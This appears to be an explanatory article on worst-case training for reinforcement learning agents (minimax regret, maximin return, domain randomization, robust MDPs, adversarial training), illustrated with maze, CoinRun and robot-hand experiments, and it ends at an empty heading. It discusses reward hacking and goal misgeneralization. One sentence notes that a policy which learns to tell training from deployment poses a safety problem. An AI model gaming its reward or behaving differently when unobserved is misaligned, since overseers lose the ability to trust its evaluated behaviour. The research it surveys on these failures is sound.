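# Training AI Systems on Their Worst-Case Environment to Prevent Environment-Specific Exploits

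## Environment-specific exploits and three ways to score a policy across environments

Worst-case training is a family of machine learning methods in which developers judge a system by its lowest score across a set of varied environments, rather than by its average score as in ordinary training. The methods are meant to address the problem that a system can score well by relying on something that holds only where it was trained, such as a quirk of a physics simulator or a gap in a suite of software tests. Such a system scores worse in other environments, where it may do nothing useful or, more troublingly, competently do something its developers never asked for.

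If a policy is scored on its worst environment, an exploit that works only in some environments should no longer raise its score. But "worst" can be defined in more than one way, and the definition can determine whether this method prevents such exploits.

### A mouse, a maze and some cheese

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in small grid mazes. The mouse could move up, down, left or right, and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. In most training runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner of at least nine in ten mazes.

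The mouse's *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that maps what the mouse observes to its next step. An *environment* is one complete maze, with its walls, its starting square and its cheese in place; many papers say "level" instead. Training adjusts the network so that the policy collects more reward. The *return* of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $e$ is the total reward it collects there. Researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that a quick route earns more than a slow one:

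$$V(\pi; e) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, counting from zero, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness in the maze or the policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, cheese reached on the eleventh step is worth $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90.

A low return can mean that the mouse did badly or that the maze is hard. *Regret* separates the two by subtracting the policy's return from the best return that any policy could get in the same maze:

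$$G(\pi; e) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; e) - V(\pi; e)$$

If walls cut the cheese off completely, the best possible return is 0. Every policy then has zero regret, however it behaves.

The corner is an *incidental feature*: it correlates with success in training but isn't part of the task. "Go to the top-left corner" is a *proxy goal* because it leads to the same behaviour as "go to the cheese" in most training mazes, but not all. A mouse that ignores the cheese and runs to the corner has found an *environment-specific exploit*. Only a *distinguishing environment*, where pursuing the proxy goal scores clearly worse than pursuing the intended goal, can expose the exploit. For a maze to be distinguishing, the cheese must be outside the corner and the mouse must be able to reach it, because pursuing either goal earns nothing if the cheese is unreachable.

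### A wrong reward and an ambiguous one

A corner-running mouse could come about in two quite different ways, and they call for different repairs.

Suppose the developers could not detect cheese, so they put a pressure plate in the corner and gave a reward of 1 when the mouse first stepped on it. Training would then produce a corner-runner because running to the corner is what they rewarded. This is *reward hacking*, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* as optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the true reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a stand-in "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes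 stand-ins that track the true reward as long as the system behaves like some baseline policy, but stop tracking it once training optimizes them heavily.

In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent trained with a correct reward learns the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one experiment, they trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still ran to the corner. In another, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. "Find the yellow thing" and "find the line" both fitted every reward the agent had received, so the training data favoured neither. The agent's preference came from the inductive bias of the network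 and the training algorithm, which is their built-in tendency towards some solutions over others.

This differs from plain incompetence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe them, and scored worse than if it had stood still.

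In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define training as ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. They proved that when training is ambiguous and the two goals diverge sharply somewhere outside it, a training method that can return any policy that is optimal in training can return one that pursues the wrong goal afterwards. The proof doesn't give the probability of this happening, which again depends on inductive bias.

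The word "proxy" is used differently in work on reward hacking and work on goal misgeneralization. In reward hacking, the "proxy reward" is the one developers actually train on. In goal misgeneralization, developers don't train on the proxy goal, but the system behaves as if it were pursuing it. The mouse, for example, is rewarded for getting cheese but behaves as if its goal were to reach corners. Reward hacking is also called "specification gaming", the term used in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that attributes it to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralization to an underspecified one. A system can have both problems at once, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

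Varying the environments seems to address ambiguity. When the reward itself is wrong, the natural counterpart is to vary the reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does this by training policies against a set of plausible rewards. The scores below treat the reward as correct and differ in how they combine returns from different mazes.

### Average return, lowest return, highest regret

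Let $p(e)$ be the share of training that environment $e$ takes up. Three scores are in common use:

$$\text{average return} = \sum_e p(e)\, V(\pi; e)$$

$$\text{lowest return} = \min_e V(\pi; e)$$

$$\text{highest regret} = \max_e G(\pi; e)$$

A developer wants to maximize the average return or the lowest return, and to minimize the highest regret. Maximizing the lowest return is the *maximin return* objective, and minimizing the highest regret is the *minimax regret* objective.

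Suppose training uses three mazes, in invented proportions. In E1, which makes up 97% of training, the cheese is in the corner. In E2, which makes up 2%, the cheese is somewhere else the mouse can reach. In E3, which makes up 1%, walls block the way to it. One mouse goes to the corner and stays there, another goes to the cheese but dawdles a little, and a third never moves.

| | E1 | E2 | E3 | Average return | Lowest return | Highest regret |
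|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | | | |
| Corner-seeker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Cheese-seeker | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.891 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Motionless mouse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The corner-seeker has the higher average return, 0.97 to 0.891. The cheese-seeker is slower in E1, the most common maze, and loses 0.1 there, or 0.097 after weighting by 97%. Its 0.9 advantage in E2 adds only 0.018 after weighting. For the two mice to tie, E2's share of training would have to rise to about 9.9%, with the increase taken from E1.

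A flawless mouse would still do better on average than the corner-seeker. It would collect 1, 0.95 and 0, for an average of 0.989, which is only 0.019 higher. Real training stops short of perfection, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues account for this in their theory by assuming that training may return any policy that scores within a small margin of the best. If that margin is at least 0.019, training may return the corner-seeker.

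Scoring each policy by its lowest return over E1 and E2 alone reverses the order, with the cheese-seeker at 0.9 and the corner-seeker at 0. These scores would be the same even if E2 made up only two mazes in a million. Adding E3 makes every policy tie at 0, even the motionless mouse, because no policy can earn anything there.

Scoring policies by their highest regret still works after adding E3. No policy could have done better in E3, so every policy has zero regret there. The corner-seeker's highest regret is 0.95, in E2. The cheese-seeker's regret is 0.1 in E1 and 0.05 in E2, so its highest is 0.1 and it ranks first by a wide margin. The motionless mouse ranks last.

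The example assumes that the set includes E2 and that the reward is correct, and the cheese-seeker's win depends on both. With only E1 and E3 in the set, the corner-seeker would win, with a maximum regret of 0 against the cheese-seeker's 0.1. If the reward came from the pressure plate instead of the cheese, and the corner were always reachable, running to the corner would be the best policy in all three mazes, with zero regret.

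*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives two payoff tables that show the same faults more starkly. In one, a cautious policy scores 0 in both of two environments, while a bold policy scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximin selects the cautious policy because its lowest score is one point higher, even though no policy succeeds in the second environment. In the other table, a generalist scores 75 in each of five environments, and each of five specialists scores 100 in four of them and 0 in the fifth. With equal weights, each specialist averages 80 and the generalist averages 75. Reweighting the environments cannot put the generalist first, because at least one specialist averages 80 or more under any weights. Minimizing the highest regret selects the generalist, whose highest regret is 25, compared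 with 100 for each specialist.

They also proved that, under three conditions, every policy that minimizes the highest regret succeeds wherever success is possible. Every return must fall either in a band of successes or in a lower band of failures, the gap between the bands must be wider than either band, and some policy must succeed wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, because it falls short of the best return only within a band. A policy that fails in a solvable environment has regret at least as large as the gap, so it cannot be the minimizer. The cheese mazes fit these conditions, because reaching the cheese earns 0.9 or more and missing it earns 0. A task with finely graded results may not fit them, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

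### Where the two worst-case rules come from

Both rules come from mid-century statistics. Wald (1945), in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, treated a statistical problem as a game in which Nature picks the true state of the world and the statistician picks a procedure that guards against the worst Nature could pick. Wald thought a statistician who knows nothing about Nature's choice might reasonably act as if Nature were hostile, though he did not assume that it is.

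In *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a review of Wald's later book, Leonard Savage pointed out that "loss" could mean two things. It could mean the negative of what a person earns, so that minimizing the largest loss is the same as maximizing the lowest return. Or it could mean regret, which is how far the person's earnings fall short of the most they could have earned in that state of the world. The two meanings rank actions identically when the best possible result is the same in every state, but otherwise the rankings can differ. Savage thought the first meaning far too pessimistic because in some problems it would mean that no amount of evidence could change what the statistician does. Similarly, when one maze is walled off, nothing the mouse does in the other mazes can raise its minimum score.

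Averaging also follows an older principle. Dennis and colleagues match training on uniformly random environments to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which gives every case equal weight when there is no reason to weight them differently. Equal weights on E1, E2 and E3 would put the cheese-seeker ahead, 0.6 to 0.33. But to apply those weights, a developer must first notice that the mazes fall into kinds according to where the cheese is, and a developer who had noticed that probably would not have put the cheese in the corner 97% of the time.

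### Choosing a policy and training one

A developer can use the table to choose among finished policies by training several mice, running each one in every maze, filling in the rows and keeping the mouse with the lowest peak regret. This selection takes little compute and is easy to check, but it can only choose from the policies that training produced. If training on the 97% mixture yields ten corner-seekers, every scoring rule will select a corner-seeker.

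Training on the objective means using the score to guide learning. The usual method alternates between finding environments where the current policy does worst and updating the policy on them. A tie is no longer harmless during training, because if "worst" means lowest return, training drifts towards mazes like E3, where the mouse earns nothing whatever it does and the policy can't learn how to improve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, the mice did badly even with the cheese in the corner. Using regret steers training away from E3, but requires the best possible return for each maze. A shortest-path calculation gives that number for a mouse and one piece of cheese, but for most tasks the developer has to estimate it.

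"Training on regret" can mean using regret to choose the policy's environments, using it as the policy's reward, or both. In grid-maze experiments, Dennis and colleagues always used regret to choose the environments but varied the agents' reward. A learned maze-builder placed walls to raise the regret, which they estimated as the gap between the returns of two navigating agents. Agents trained on the ordinary reward for reaching the goal learned more complex behaviour than agents trained on regret, probably because regret is a noisy reward that depends on the other agent's result, which an agent can neither observe nor control. But in tests on unfamiliar mazes, the settings that worked best also trained the agents on regret.

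## Domain randomization: training on the average of many environments

*Domain randomization* is the simplest way to train on varied environments. Developers draw environments at random from a fixed distribution, without searching for bad ones, and train the policy to raise its average return over them. The method comes from robotics, where training in a physics simulator is cheap and safe but the policy often fails on the real machine. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) notes that this happens partly because policies tend to exploit quirks of the simulator, with behaviour that no real robot could carry out.

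The procedure has four steps:

1. Developers list the simulator's parameters that might differ from reality, such as masses, friction and sensor noise, and choose a range for each.
2. At the start of each episode, which is one attempt at the task, a program draws a value for every parameter, usually uniformly from its range.
3. The policy acts in the resulting environment. Most values stay fixed until the episode ends.
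4. The learning algorithm updates the policy on the rewards from many such episodes, and the cycle repeats.

If $\xi$ stands for the drawn values, $p(\xi)$ for their distribution and $e_\xi$ for the environment they produce, training looks for

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[V(\pi; e_\xi)\big]$$

Domain randomization maximizes the average return across environments, using weights that the developer chooses. It differs from worst-case training because a policy can fail in the hardest tenth of the environments and still have the highest average return if it gains enough in the others. Developers use it for much the same purpose, though. They can't simulate the real world exactly, so they hope that a policy that does well across a wide enough range of simulated environments will handle the real world as one more variation.

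Randomizing a feature also makes it useless as a shortcut. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) splits what a network observes into a relevant part, such as an object's position, and an irrelevant part, such as its texture. If the right answer doesn't depend on texture, minimizing the average error over random textures pushes the network to ignore it. This affects only the features that designers thought to randomize.

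### From random textures to a Rubik's Cube

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used only simulated images to train networks to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. They varied the lights, the camera position, the texture of every surface and the number of distracting objects (zero to ten). The textures were plain colours, gradients and checks, and were not meant to look realistic. The average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 photographs of eight geometric shapes, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot guided by two of the most reliable networks picked up its target in 38 of 40 trials.

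They then removed parts of the method. Accuracy dropped sharply when they trained with fewer than 1,000 textures. Without distractors in training, the error on real scenes with distractors rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, while the error on a lone object rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm. Each kind of variation seems to have protected mainly against the same kind of variation in real scenes. Tobin and colleagues kept the height of the table constant because they were estimating positions from one uncalibrated camera. Their detectors could therefore rely on that height, and would presumably misplace objects on a taller table.

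Peng and colleagues randomized physics instead of appearance. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target, and they varied 95 parameters, some very widely. For example, each link of the arm could weigh between a quarter and four times its default mass. They compared policies with and without memory, and the best had an LSTM, a network component that carries information from one step to the next.

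| Policy | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, no randomization | 0.51 | 0 | 10 |
| No memory, randomized | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
| Sees its last eight states and actions, randomized | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
| LSTM, randomized | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |

With so few trials, 0.67 and 0.70 are indistinguishable, but the gap between 0 and 0.89 is clearly real. Some parameters mattered far more than others, and it would have been hard to guess beforehand that timing mattered more than mass. When the researchers kept the masses of the arm's links constant in training, the LSTM policy still succeeded 64% of the time on the real arm. It succeeded 29% of the time when they kept the delay between actions constant, and 25% when they left out simulated sensor noise.

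Choosing 95 ranges by hand is laborious, and *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) automated the process. Its method, *automatic domain randomization*, starts from a single environment calibrated to the real robot. From time to time, it sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and measures how the policy does there. If the average result beats an upper threshold, it widens the range a little. If the result falls below a lower threshold, it shrinks the range. Worst-case training would instead stay on the environments where the policy fails. Shrinking the range keeps the task learnable, and in the paper's comparison, policies that faced wide ranges from the start took much longer to learn.

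They first tested the method on turning a block in a robot hand to one target orientation after another, up to 50 in a row. A policy trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. One trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand, and a much longer run reached 46.7 and 32.0. Choosing between the first two by simulated score would have meant picking the one that did worse on the real hand, although the simulated test favored that policy because its environments were very similar to those of the hand-chosen ranges. Hand-tuned randomization had also turned out to be specific to one setup. A policy from the team's previous project had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but only 4.0 after they changed the hardware.

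For the cube, an ordinary solver program worked out the moves and the policy had to carry them out. The test sequence needed 26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube. The best policy completed it in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six. The policy with hand-chosen ranges never got halfway. These results relied on a cube with built-in sensors for its face angles; with cameras alone, the best policy got halfway twice and never finished.

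The vision network is a clearer example of a score that holds only in training. On simulated images, its error in judging the cube's orientation was 4.0° without randomization and 6.5° with it, so a test in simulation alone would have favored the unrandomized network. On real images, the error was 128.8° without randomization and 7.8° with it.

### Randomization in robotics now

Domain randomization has become standard for humanoid robots that walk and handle objects, according to *FADA* (2026), a paper on adapting humanoid controllers to new conditions. The randomized parameters are much the same as in 2017. *ZEST* (2026), which trains robots in athletic movements, varies friction, link masses and sensor noise and pushes the simulated robot at random moments. *Imagine2Real* (2026) varies the mass of the object a humanoid handles from 0.05 to 1.5 kg and applies a push every one to five seconds.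 *AdaptManip* (2026) ran a policy for lifting and delivering boxes on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further tuning.

Developers still decide much of what to randomize by testing on hardware. *HuMBLE* (2026) added random bumps to the simulated ground because a G1 robot's ankles were too stiff when it first ran the final policy. For another robot, the Atlas R1, it randomized joint friction because the ankle linkage tended to stick. Randomization doesn't make up for a poor simulator. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, describes work on four-legged robots in which researchers first had to model the motors better and then randomize only what remained uncertain. The review also covers methods that set the ranges from real data, such as SimOpt, which adjusts the distribution until simulated movements match recorded ones.

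All these teams can watch the robot fail and go back to the simulator. The HuMBLE team, for example, found its missing parameter by looking at the ankles. A developer who can't test the system in the setting that matters has to get the ranges right beforehand.

### When a good average guarantees a good worst case

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) study when a policy trained this way is guaranteed to do well in the real world. In their basic model, the simulator offers $M$ environments with equal probability, and one of them behaves exactly like the real world. The policy doesn't know which one it is in, but it can use everything it has observed during the episode. They assume that training finds the policy $\pi_{DR}$ with the highest average return, and they define the *sim-to-real gap* as the regret of $\pi_{DR}$ in the real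 environment.

The first step of the proof connects averages to worst cases. Suppose some policy has regret of at most $C$ in every environment. Its average regret is then at most $C$ too. Since $\pi_{DR}$ has the highest average return, its average regret can't be larger. Regret is never negative, so no single environment can contribute more than the whole average:

$$p(e)\,G(\pi_{DR}; e) \;\le\; \sum_{e'} p(e')\,G(\pi_{DR}; e') \;\le\; C, \qquad \text{so} \qquad G(\pi_{DR}; e) \le \frac{C}{p(e)}$$

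With $M$ equally likely environments, this is $MC$. Averaging therefore gives a worst-case guarantee, but it weakens in proportion to how rare an environment is.

The guarantee depends on training finding the exact optimum. In the three mazes of the previous section, the corner-seeker falls only 0.019 short of the best average. E2 makes up 2% of training, so by the same reasoning this shortfall allows a regret of 0.019/0.02 = 0.95 there, which is exactly the corner-seeker's regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem on rare distinguishing environments builds on the same weakness.

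To bound $C$, Chen and colleagues construct a policy that learns about its environment as it goes and acts on what it has learned. For episodes of $H$ steps, this gives

$$\text{gap} = O\Big(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\Big)$$

The notation $O(\cdot)$ gives the rate of growth and leaves out constant factors. $D$ is an upper bound on the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other by the best route. Ignoring the logarithm, making an episode four times as long at most doubles the bound on the total loss, so the bound on the loss per step halves. If every pair of environments differs clearly in at least one situation, the policy can tell them apart early, and the gap grows only with a power of the logarithm of $H$. Without that condition, no policy can do much better than the square root, because for any policy some set of environments produces a gap of order $\sqrt{DMH}$.

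This is also why memory helps. A policy without memory has to respond to each situation in a way that suits every level of friction. One with memory can push the puck, see how far it slides and adjust the next push. Chen and colleagues conclude that without memory the worst-case loss can grow in proportion to the length of the episode. Akkaya and colleagues found signs of this kind of adaptation in their robot hand. In simulation, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. Flips slowed down again when the researchers wiped the policy's memory halfway through. A small separate network could also predict from that memory, with over 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. This ability to identify the environment becomes a safety problem if a policy learns to tell training from deployment.

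Real robots meet the theorem's conditions only loosely. The limit $D$ rules out irreversible mistakes, but a robot hand that drops its cube can't pick it up again. Chen and colleagues show that without this limit, the gap can be of the same order as the episode's length. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) points out that every bound of this kind known to its authors requires a finite set of possible actions, whereas robot motors usually take continuous commands. The theory explains why averaging can work better than its objective suggests, but it doesn't guarantee the performance of any particular robot.

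### How the choice of ranges decides the outcome

Friction can take infinitely many values, so a simulator almost never draws the real one exactly. For such cases, Chen and colleagues require that the policy's return change smoothly near the real environment, and the main part of their bound is divided by the probability of drawing an environment close to it. Widening a parameter's range lowers that probability. Doubling the ranges of ten independent, uniformly distributed parameters cuts the share of training near the real values by a factor of about a thousand. Narrowing the ranges risks excluding the real values, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

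*FADA* reports that broad randomization often yields overly conservative policies, and *ZEST* warns that too much variability can make them either too conservative or too aggressive. Practitioners usually choose how much to randomize by trial and error, which is slow on hardware. In *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021) trained 60 policies for a grasping arm under 20 randomization settings, and each policy took 60 to 75 minutes to evaluate on the real arm. To avoid most of that work, they ranked the policies by combining a score for performance in simulated environments held back from training with a score for how closely real camera images resembled what the policy had processed in training.

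Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) optimized the distribution itself in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*. An inner loop trains a policy on the current distribution, and an outer loop changes the distribution to raise that policy's return in the target environment. In tests that used a second simulator in place of the real world, the optimized distributions beat reasonable defaults by 102% on average for a hopping robot and 80% for a walking one. The method needs returns from the target environment, so it can't help with an environment that nobody can sample.

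Even inside a fixed range, uniform sampling can waste most of the training. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) trained policies to land a simulated spacecraft whose engine strength varied from 8 to 20, with a default of 13. Weak engines made landing harder, so sampling uniformly from the full range produced mostly easy landings. Policies trained this way failed with weak engines, while policies trained only on strengths of 8 to 11 did better across the whole range.

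Their remedy was a second learner that proposes engine strengths. It earns a reward when a classifier can distinguish the policy's behaviour at the proposed strength from its behaviour at the default. On two real robot arms, policies trained this way did at least as well as those trained with uniform sampling, and their results varied less. But in an early version, the range of strengths began at 6, where the craft hits the ground too fast whatever the policy does. The second learner concentrated on these nearly impossible landings, and the policy degenerated. Uniform sampling would have chosen strengths below 8 in only about a seventh of episodes, though Mehta and colleagues warn that those episodes can also undo good behaviour.

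### A coin that moved in 2% of levels

In the robot experiments, the goal was clearly to move the puck to the target, and randomization helped the policy do this under different physics. A policy can also learn the wrong goal, and CoinRun is the standard test of whether varied training prevents that. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced this simple video game to measure how well agents play levels they have never played before. The agent starts on the far left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin on the far right.

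A program generates as many different levels as a developer wants, so training is already highly randomized. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. To test whether the agent was aiming for the end wall, they made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, so "move right" describes its proxy goal better than "go to the wall".

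Success rates alone would hide this. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, reports that a similar agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than an agent that couldn't see the coin, which bumped into it on the way in 55.50%.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some share of the levels. Randomizing just 2% of levels made the agents go after the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped more. Training on average return had this effect even though the incentive was tiny. If an agent that ignores the coin picks it up by accident about 55% of the time, it misses the coin in 45% of the randomized levels, or 0.9% of all training levels.

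The 2% is not a general threshold, and the agents in this experiment had met the same kinds of tests in training. Variation sometimes also helps agents on kinds of tests they haven't met. When Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of every training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner of a maze, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. Running to the corner probably worked nearly as well as looking for the cheese, because the cheese was always close by.

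## Maximizing the lowest return, and why it fails when some environments are impossible

Unlike domain randomization, maximin training gives full weight to whichever environment the policy does worst in, however rare it is. Operations researchers worked out the theory for small problems long before anyone tried it with neural networks, and their version shows the method's assumptions most clearly.

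### Robust Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and *transition probabilities*, which are the chances of reaching each next state after a given action in a given state. Developers usually estimate these probabilities from data. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) point out in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the estimates are often far from accurate and that the best policy can be very sensitive to the errors.

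A *robust* Markov decision process replaces the single estimate with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$, which holds all the transition probabilities that the developers consider possible. Each member $P$ of the set amounts to one environment, and the objective is maximin return:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} V(\pi; P)$$

*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) builds the set from statistical confidence regions. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true probabilities, the chosen policy has at least a 95% chance of earning the computed minimum or more in reality.

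Developers can solve an ordinary Markov decision process with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the reward from the best next action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The robust version adds a minimum over the probabilities, as if a hostile nature, like the one in Wald's game, picked them after seeing the action:

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

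Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of possible probabilities for action $a$ in state $s$. To solve the equation, a program starts with any guess for $V$, computes the right-hand side for every state, and repeats with the new values until they settle. Suppose a mouse can take a dry path worth 0.8 for certain, or a wet ledge that leads to cheese worth 1 with an estimated probability of 0.85 and otherwise to a fall worth 0. Under the ordinary equation, the ledge is worth 0.85, so the mouse takes it. If the data allow any probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the ledge is worth 0.5 under the robust equation, so the mouse takes the path. For the sets Iyengar studied, the extra computation is modest.

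The equation assumes *rectangularity*, which means that nature chooses the probabilities separately in each state, so a choice in one state never limits the choices in another. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that without this assumption, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it in polynomial time in every case.

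In practice the assumption is often false. A floor with unknown friction usually has roughly the same friction everywhere, but under rectangularity it can be icy exactly where ice does the most harm. An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows how this lowers the return that can be guaranteed. A robot starts on one of two patches with equal probability. On the first it earns $1-p$, and on the second it can decline a gamble and earn 0 or accept it and earn $2p-1$, where $p$ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. If $p$ is the same on both patches, accepting half the time guarantees an average of 0.25 whatever $p$ is. If $p$ can be 1 on the first patch and 0 on the second, the best guarantee is 0. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that uncertainties in different states are often correlated in practice, but that the usual robust Bellman operators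 don't exist for uncertainty sets with such correlations.

Whether nature can change its choice over time also matters. In Iyengar's finite-horizon model, nature can pick new probabilities at each step, and the best policy needs only the current state. Memory helps when nature must choose once and keep that choice. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but the policy isn't told which action is better. Without memory, it can do no better than pick between them with equal probability each time, which guarantees a return of 2.37 at $\gamma = 0.9$. With memory, it can pick at random once, observe the result and then always use the better action, which guarantees 4.29. Rectangularity with repeated choice therefore rules out the kind of adaptation that helped Peng and colleagues' robot arm.

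### Adversaries that push, and training on the worst tenth

A program can't list every state of a walking robot, so deep-learning methods look for bad cases by sampling or by training a second network to produce them. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a second network. They reasoned that an error in a simulator acts on a robot like an extra force. For instance, unexpectedly high friction is like a force that opposes motion where the foot touches the ground.

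They trained two networks together in a physics simulator. The *protagonist* controlled a simulated body, and the *adversary* pushed it at points they had chosen, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper. The adversary's reward at each step was the negative of the protagonist's. Training alternated between improving the protagonist for several rounds with the adversary fixed and improving the adversary with the protagonist fixed. For example, when a cart balancing a pole was already moving fast, the adversary learned to push it in the direction of travel, because pushing the other way would have helped the cart slow down.

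Pinto and colleagues then compared the best policies from this training with the best from ordinary training, with nothing pushing the body during the test:

| Task | Average return, ordinary training | Average return, trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Two-legged walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |

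On these undisturbed tests, training with an adversary improved results by 7–8% in two tasks and made almost no difference in the others. It helped most when the body's mass or the friction changed. Policies trained with an adversary generally kept more of their return under these changes, although training had used only one mass and one friction value. Training against the adversary's forces seems to have prepared the policies for variations that nobody had listed, which is an advantage over randomizing a fixed list of parameters.

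The developer controls how bad the worst case can be by limiting the adversary's strength. At zero strength, the method is ordinary training. Pinto and colleagues warn that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the protagonist from doing the task. Even a reasonable limit may not keep training stable. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that the adversary can learn faster than the protagonist, which produces overly aggressive disturbances. The paper proposes restraining the adversary through the training objective without changing the task's reward.

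The sampling route needs no second network. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, trained on the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of sampled environments:

1. A program draws 240 environments from a fixed distribution and runs the policy once in each.
2. It sorts the runs by return and keeps the lowest fraction $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, that leaves 24 runs.
3. The learning algorithm updates the policy on those runs only, and the cycle repeats.

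This approximately maximizes a quantity known in finance as *conditional value at risk*:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(\pi; e) \,\big|\, V(\pi; e) \le Q_\epsilon\big]$$

where $Q_\epsilon$ is the return that the policy falls below in a fraction $\epsilon$ of environments. Setting $\epsilon = 1$ gives ordinary domain randomization, and shrinking $\epsilon$ towards zero approaches the plain minimum. The researchers tested the method on a simulated hopper whose torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia varied.

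| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| All sampled environments ($\epsilon = 1$) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst tenth ($\epsilon = 0.1$) | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst twentieth ($\epsilon = 0.05$) | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Training on the worst tenth more than doubled the return at the 10th percentile and lowered the mean by only 5%. Halving $\epsilon$ again barely changed the 5th percentile and lowered both the 10th percentile and the mean, perhaps because each update then used only 12 runs. The policy also coped with a broad range of torso masses when trained with a constant mass, though less well than when trained with varying masses.

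Training on only a small fraction $\epsilon$ of runs, those with the lowest returns, made learning unstable when done from the start. An untrained policy can learn mostly what to avoid from its worst runs, and Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest that penalizing these runs discourages the exploration needed to find good behaviour. They therefore trained on all the runs for the first 100 updates and on the worst fraction for the next 100.

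### What one impossible environment does

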